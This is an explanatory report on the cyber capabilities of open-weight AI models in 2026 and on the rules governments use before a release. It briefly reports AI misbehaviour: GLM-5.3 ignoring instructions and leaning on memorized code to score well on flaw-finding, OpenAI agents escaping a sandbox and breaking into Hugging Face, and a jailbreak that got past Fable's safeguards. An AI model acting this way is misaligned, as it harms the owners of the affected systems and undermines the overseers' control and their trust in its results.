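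In October, Irregular, the security firm that had helped with Anthropic's tests earlier in the year, published another assessment. It tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3 on simulated multi-step attacks based on 13 real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

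Irregular also found that some scores may overstate the models' ability to discover flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code memorized from training played some part. Comparing code with a memorized original can reveal a planted flaw, but it is little help in finding one that was always there. Closed models also use memorized code in this way. However, memorization cannot easily explain the previously unknown browser flaws found in Anthropic's experiment, so GLM-5.3 must have some real skill at discovery.

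GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. A small security team that connects the model to its live systems gets a skilled agent that sometimes ignores instructions, with no developer monitoring it for problems.

All three assessments came after publication, CAISI's by 20 days, Anthropic's by 32 days and Irregular's by about two months. That was too late to influence Z.AI's decision to publish, though defenders could still use the assessments as a warning.

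Models can be tested before their weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the deadline, so Moonshot could still have reconsidered if the results had been much more worrying. The two institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but that it was well behind the best models. It achieved full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

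### Leaving hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its next model less dangerous before anyone could download it. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and published the weights on 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, hacking material, including tasks in finding flaws, had got into two later stages of training, one that used text and one that used reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming work.

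Moonshot measured the effect of these precautions by comparing the model with a similar version trained without them. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the version without the precautions scored 90.5% and the published one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reports that the model's predecessor scored 33%.

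The filtering therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points by which the score would otherwise have risen from one model to the next. The model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. This fits the earlier worry that filtering would do little to limit a skill so close to ordinary programming.

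An attacker can also make up part of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts with the published model would succeed about 96% of the time, a higher rate than for a single attempt with the unfiltered version. In practice, models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, so a second attempt would help less than this. It would help most in searching code for flaws, where a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm.

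The reduction is still harder to undo than refusals, which people stripped from GLM-5.3 within days. Adding the missing skill to K3.1 Pro requires training the model, which takes suitable practice tasks and enough computing power for about three trillion parameters. A lone criminal is unlikely to manage this, but a government could, and so could a security company, which might then publish the result for everyone.

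Such an effort might work, because Z.AI greatly improved GLM-5.3 by adding the same general kind of practice that Moonshot removed. Moonshot compared only two finished models, so its results don't show how much training would close the 9.5-point gap. Before publishing a filtered Tern, its developer should have a team try such training on the filtered model.

Weakening the model's hacking skills also takes them away from honest users. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention, but a volunteer who maintains one of those systems also gets the weaker model. With a hosted model, Moonshot could have given the volunteer the stronger version and everyone else the weaker one, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable.

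Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is useful because it rules out being the first to make a new level of attack freely available. But it is weak if the frontier includes restricted models such as Mythos, because Moonshot could then keep the promise while publishing a model that matches them, giving their abilities to people who had never had them. The limit would also rise each time another company released a stronger model.

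A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. The proposal gave Moonshot a good reason to advertise its precautions, although the filtering must have started earlier.

The two companies' methods apply at different stages, so a developer could use both. If Tern's developer had removed hacking exercises during training, it could still offer the model as a hosted service for some weeks, let outside institutes test it and give maintainers time to fix their software. The filtering would make the worst result those testers could get less severe, and the developer could still cancel publication because of what they found. For a model that remained as capable as GLM-5.3, the hosted period would have to last months to make open-source software much safer.

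### What people have done with the models since

There is little public evidence of real attacks or successful defence with either model. The outside assessments of GLM-5.3 describe only tests on benchmarks, simulated networks and isolated machines. In the week Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This shows that attackers were interested in such tools, but the attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

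The evidence of defensive benefit is a little better, though most of it also comes from before publication. Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2. Z.AI and its partners found the flaws in the ledger while they still controlled access, so those discoveries are evidence for the restricted stage of the release. The clearest defensive result from GLM-5.3 itself may be the browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found and reported while testing how dangerous the model was.

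The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring. By early December, K3.1 Pro had been downloadable for just a month, and victims rarely learn which model an intruder used. Private defensive work is also hard to see, because a company that fixes its own software has no reason to announce which model helped.

The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The risk from GLM-5.3 may grow for a while as people learn to use it with better tools, until enough potential targets have fixed their software. The model's Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in one month. Some of these will be automated or repeated, and Z.AI cannot know what the rest were for.

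## What can governments require before a release?

GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for 20 days when the US government's testers published their assessment of it. To influence a release, officials need information about the model, or authority over its developer, beforehand. Since 2025, new laws and orders have given them some of each.

| Rule | What the developer must do | When | Can officials stop a release? |
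|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | In force since January 2026; report due by launch | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, and register with the state | From 1 January 2027 | Only if the developer has not registered or paid its fees |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; under the Code, send regulators a report on each model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; report normally due by launch | Yes, within the EU |
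| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing; it may offer the government early access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Not under the order |
| US export controls | Get a licence before foreigners may use a named model | Whenever the Commerce Department orders it | In effect, yes |
| China's rules for public AI services | Pass a security assessment and register, for services that could influence public opinion | Before launch in China | Yes, for services in China |

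### California and New York

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks and protect unreleased weights. A company that breaks its own safety promises now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, rather than only embarrassment, but that is a small sum for a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model.

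By launch day, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. The report does not need the state government's approval, so Tern's developer could publish it and the weights at the same time. The developer would face no more requirements under the law than a company launching a chatbot.

The law excludes the risk from information only if people can already get it from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a danger simply because a rival's model gives the same answers. This partly deals with the problem of small increases in risk adding up.

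SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries stay confidential. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

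The definition of such an incident is narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI break-in of the year, fell far below those thresholds. A lawyer might still fit it under a fourth heading, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. California may therefore have had no right to a report on the break-in.

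New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law drops a provision that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

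New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe that one has happened, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new state office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. PolicyRisk notes that a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but a developer meets it by naming its owners and paying its share, regardless of what its model can do.

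### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

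The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU or order its withdrawal.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model, usually by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. In California, by contrast, the developer discloses its findings to everyone (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Outside researchers therefore have less to check under the Code than in California, though European officials can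 see more than the public does.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act requires reports of serious incidents involving models but defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, the finished products built around models. If an unreleased model broke into somebody's server, its developer could argue that the definition doesn't cover the incident because no finished product was involved. The Code partly fills this gap by setting reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for companies that sign it.

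A developer that publishes a model's weights under a truly free licence is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. For models that do, the Code calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and for developers to take account of how they plan to release the model. No safeguard tested so far reliably survives fine-tuning by someone who holds the weights. So the Code, read strictly, would allow Tern's developer to publish the weights only if Tern were acceptably safe without its safeguards, which is close to OpenAI's worst-case test for gpt-oss.

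Regulators have less power over people who alter the model after release. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating someone as the developer of a new model only if their changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

Europe has not yet used its strongest powers against a model with dangerous hacking skills. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission relied on developers' existing cybersecurity duties and supported a staged release, according to techieray, a newsletter on AI regulation.

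### How OpenAI fits its practice to the rules

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires.

| Duty | What OpenAI's document says it does |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds | Three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control |
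| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Writes down why, and what could make that reasoning fail |
| Report on each model | Prepares a single type of report for both jurisdictions |
| Keep the EU report current | Considers an update every six months, or sooner if the risk has materially changed |
| Manage internal use | Covers some internal models, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight |
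| Report incidents | Investigates, then checks which laws require a report |

The law has made OpenAI address harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in campaigns to sway elections. The newer document covers this danger, but OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework does not track it. OpenAI admits that its approach to manipulation is exploratory, and it has set no tiers. It argues that monitoring after launch works better against manipulation than testing before launch. That may be true of a hosted model, but monitoring does not help when the weights are published.

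OpenAI treats a model's test score as a lower bound on its abilities, since better tools may bring out more. That is sensible, and it makes the document's vague parts matter more. The tiers describe abilities in words, and the decision rests on a "holistic judgment". Neither California nor the EU sets a numerical threshold that OpenAI has to meet.

OpenAI also promises in the document that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. Six weeks later, its agents got out of one and broke into Hugging Face. A court might accept that OpenAI had kept its promise even though the restriction failed. But SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, so a prosecutor can at least ask whether it did. If OpenAI had made the same promise in a blog post in 2024, nobody could have sued over it under the act, which had not yet been passed.

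### Washington's month of reversals

The Trump administration came to office promising to leave AI companies alone. It gradually changed its mind because of Mythos Preview. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that an early draft of an executive order would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The White House pulled the draft on 21 May, reportedly because the president worried about losing ground to China.

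Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as the companies in Glasswing. Public release may come much later, although people often describe the 30 days as a wait before it.

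The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of hacking ability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence or clearance before release.

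Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality that evening, so it switched off both models for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

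The government acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The examples Anthropic saw involved a few minor, known flaws, and it found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had said at launch that some narrow jailbreaks would get through, and it argued that no company could release a frontier model if each one justified a recall.

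Anthropic was defending its main product, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, Fable added little risk of the kind that worried the government. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether it knew of something worse.

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch and objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from everyone, including defenders. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

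Around the same time, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. GovConWire reports that Anthropic also committed to giving the government access before release, which the June order had described as voluntary.

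### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October. He had made the case at greater length in August, in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The government chose the standards, chose who got early access and decided when the public could have a model. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a government request as optional.

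Critics with different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary approval system.

The administration's answer begins with the order, which explicitly disclaims licensing. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official also told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). On this account, officials resolved an urgent problem with a single company.

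That account is partly plausible. Officials who learn late on a Friday that a model with strong hacking skills has a faulty safeguard may reasonably want it switched off while they find out more. They can restore a hosted model on Monday but cannot undo the theft of a hospital database. However, such a precaution should last days and have a stated reason, and this one lasted nearly three weeks without one. The account also does not explain why the government decided who could have GPT-5.6 first, when there was no emergency.

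Conner is therefore right about the government's power, though "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the conditions and appeal a refusal, but the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Two months later, Conner still could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that has made its tests useful.

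The legal authority for such requirements is also uncertain. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully require a licence without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Commerce Department instead based its order on export law, reasoning that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. The Atlantic Council considers export law a poor fit because export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, while the order cut off a whole class of people from an entire service.

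### China's plans

China regulates AI through additions to existing law and rules for particular services. It had no single AI law by late 2026, though its government plans further legislation. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 include duties on AI governance, according to techieray. Companies generally need a security assessment and registration before they offer chatbots to the Chinese public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls this a veto over which AI products people may use and what those products may output.

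That veto works on a service in China but is much less suited to a model file that a programmer in Brazil downloads. For open models, China has relied more on guidance. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and settle who is responsible for security. Clear responsibilities would help, since it is now unclear who must act when a stranger alters a published model. A list of prohibited uses, however, will not stop someone who already intends to break the law.

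The export controls that China proposed in October would have more force, but their size limit is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. It would cover Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.3, which is much smaller and better at hacking. The proposal's separate limits on hacking tools might still cover GLM-5.3.

### Once the weights are out, or come from abroad

A government can order a domestic developer to take down a model's download page, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. If the developer is abroad, the government may not be able to take down even the page. Export controls are especially hard to use in that case, because they govern what leaves a country, and an American official worried about GLM-5.3 is dealing with a model that has come in.

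Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Large models require many advanced chips, and most people who lack them rent time from a cloud company. A government can restrict access to both the chips and the cloud services. For example, it could forbid American clouds to run a Chinese model. US officials considered this for Kimi K3 but backed off. Such a ban would hinder poorly equipped criminals, but it would also take a cheap model away from startups that depend on it, and it wouldn't stop a foreign state with its own chips. These controls also work less well for smaller models, such as the version of GLM-5.3 that wrote a working attack for about $20.

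Some measures work wherever a model comes from. The June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would confirm software flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. This addresses the shortage of human labour that slowed Glasswing. It would protect a hospital equally well against attackers using Mythos, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. But the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

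### What a review costs

A review takes time that defenders could have used. The order's 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, so banks that need it to repair their software have to wait. Defenders had a head start of roughly 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced. A 30-day review would use about a fifth of that, and the 90 days in the abandoned draft would have used nearly two thirds. The government could avoid most of this loss by testing a model while the first defenders are using it.

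RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, warns that limits on American releases will also hand foreign markets to Chinese rivals. A 12-day delay, like the one for GPT-5.6, seems too short to do this, because the best open models are about four months behind in hacking. Unpredictability is more damaging. A Canadian hospital that lost Fable overnight has good reason to choose a Chinese model next time, even a weaker one, because nobody can switch it off.

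Officials have a fair case for keeping some of the process secret, since attackers can learn from a published test what a model can do, and developers can train for it. They have a much weaker case for hiding the rules. Tech Policy Press suggests that the government publish the threshold that triggers a review and keep only the tests classified, much as it publishes the processor speeds that bring a chip under export controls. Tern's developer could then tell before training whether to plan for a review.

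Secrecy also makes political misuse easier. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the administration was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the shutdown owed more to this feud than to fear of the model. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence against a simple grudge, since the government had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, but they do not show that it would treat two companies alike.

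Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a clear and fair process. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and perhaps a congressional override. A deadline for the government's decision would also help. If officials miss it, the developer could be allowed to release a hosted model, because officials can still have the model withdrawn if they find a problem later.

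The same rule would be reckless for a dangerous model's weights, because a review that finishes late is useless. Yet the White House's August exemption excludes open-weight models from its testing. A law that closed this gap would face a constitutional problem that a rule for hosted services might avoid. American courts rarely let the government block speech in advance, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide.
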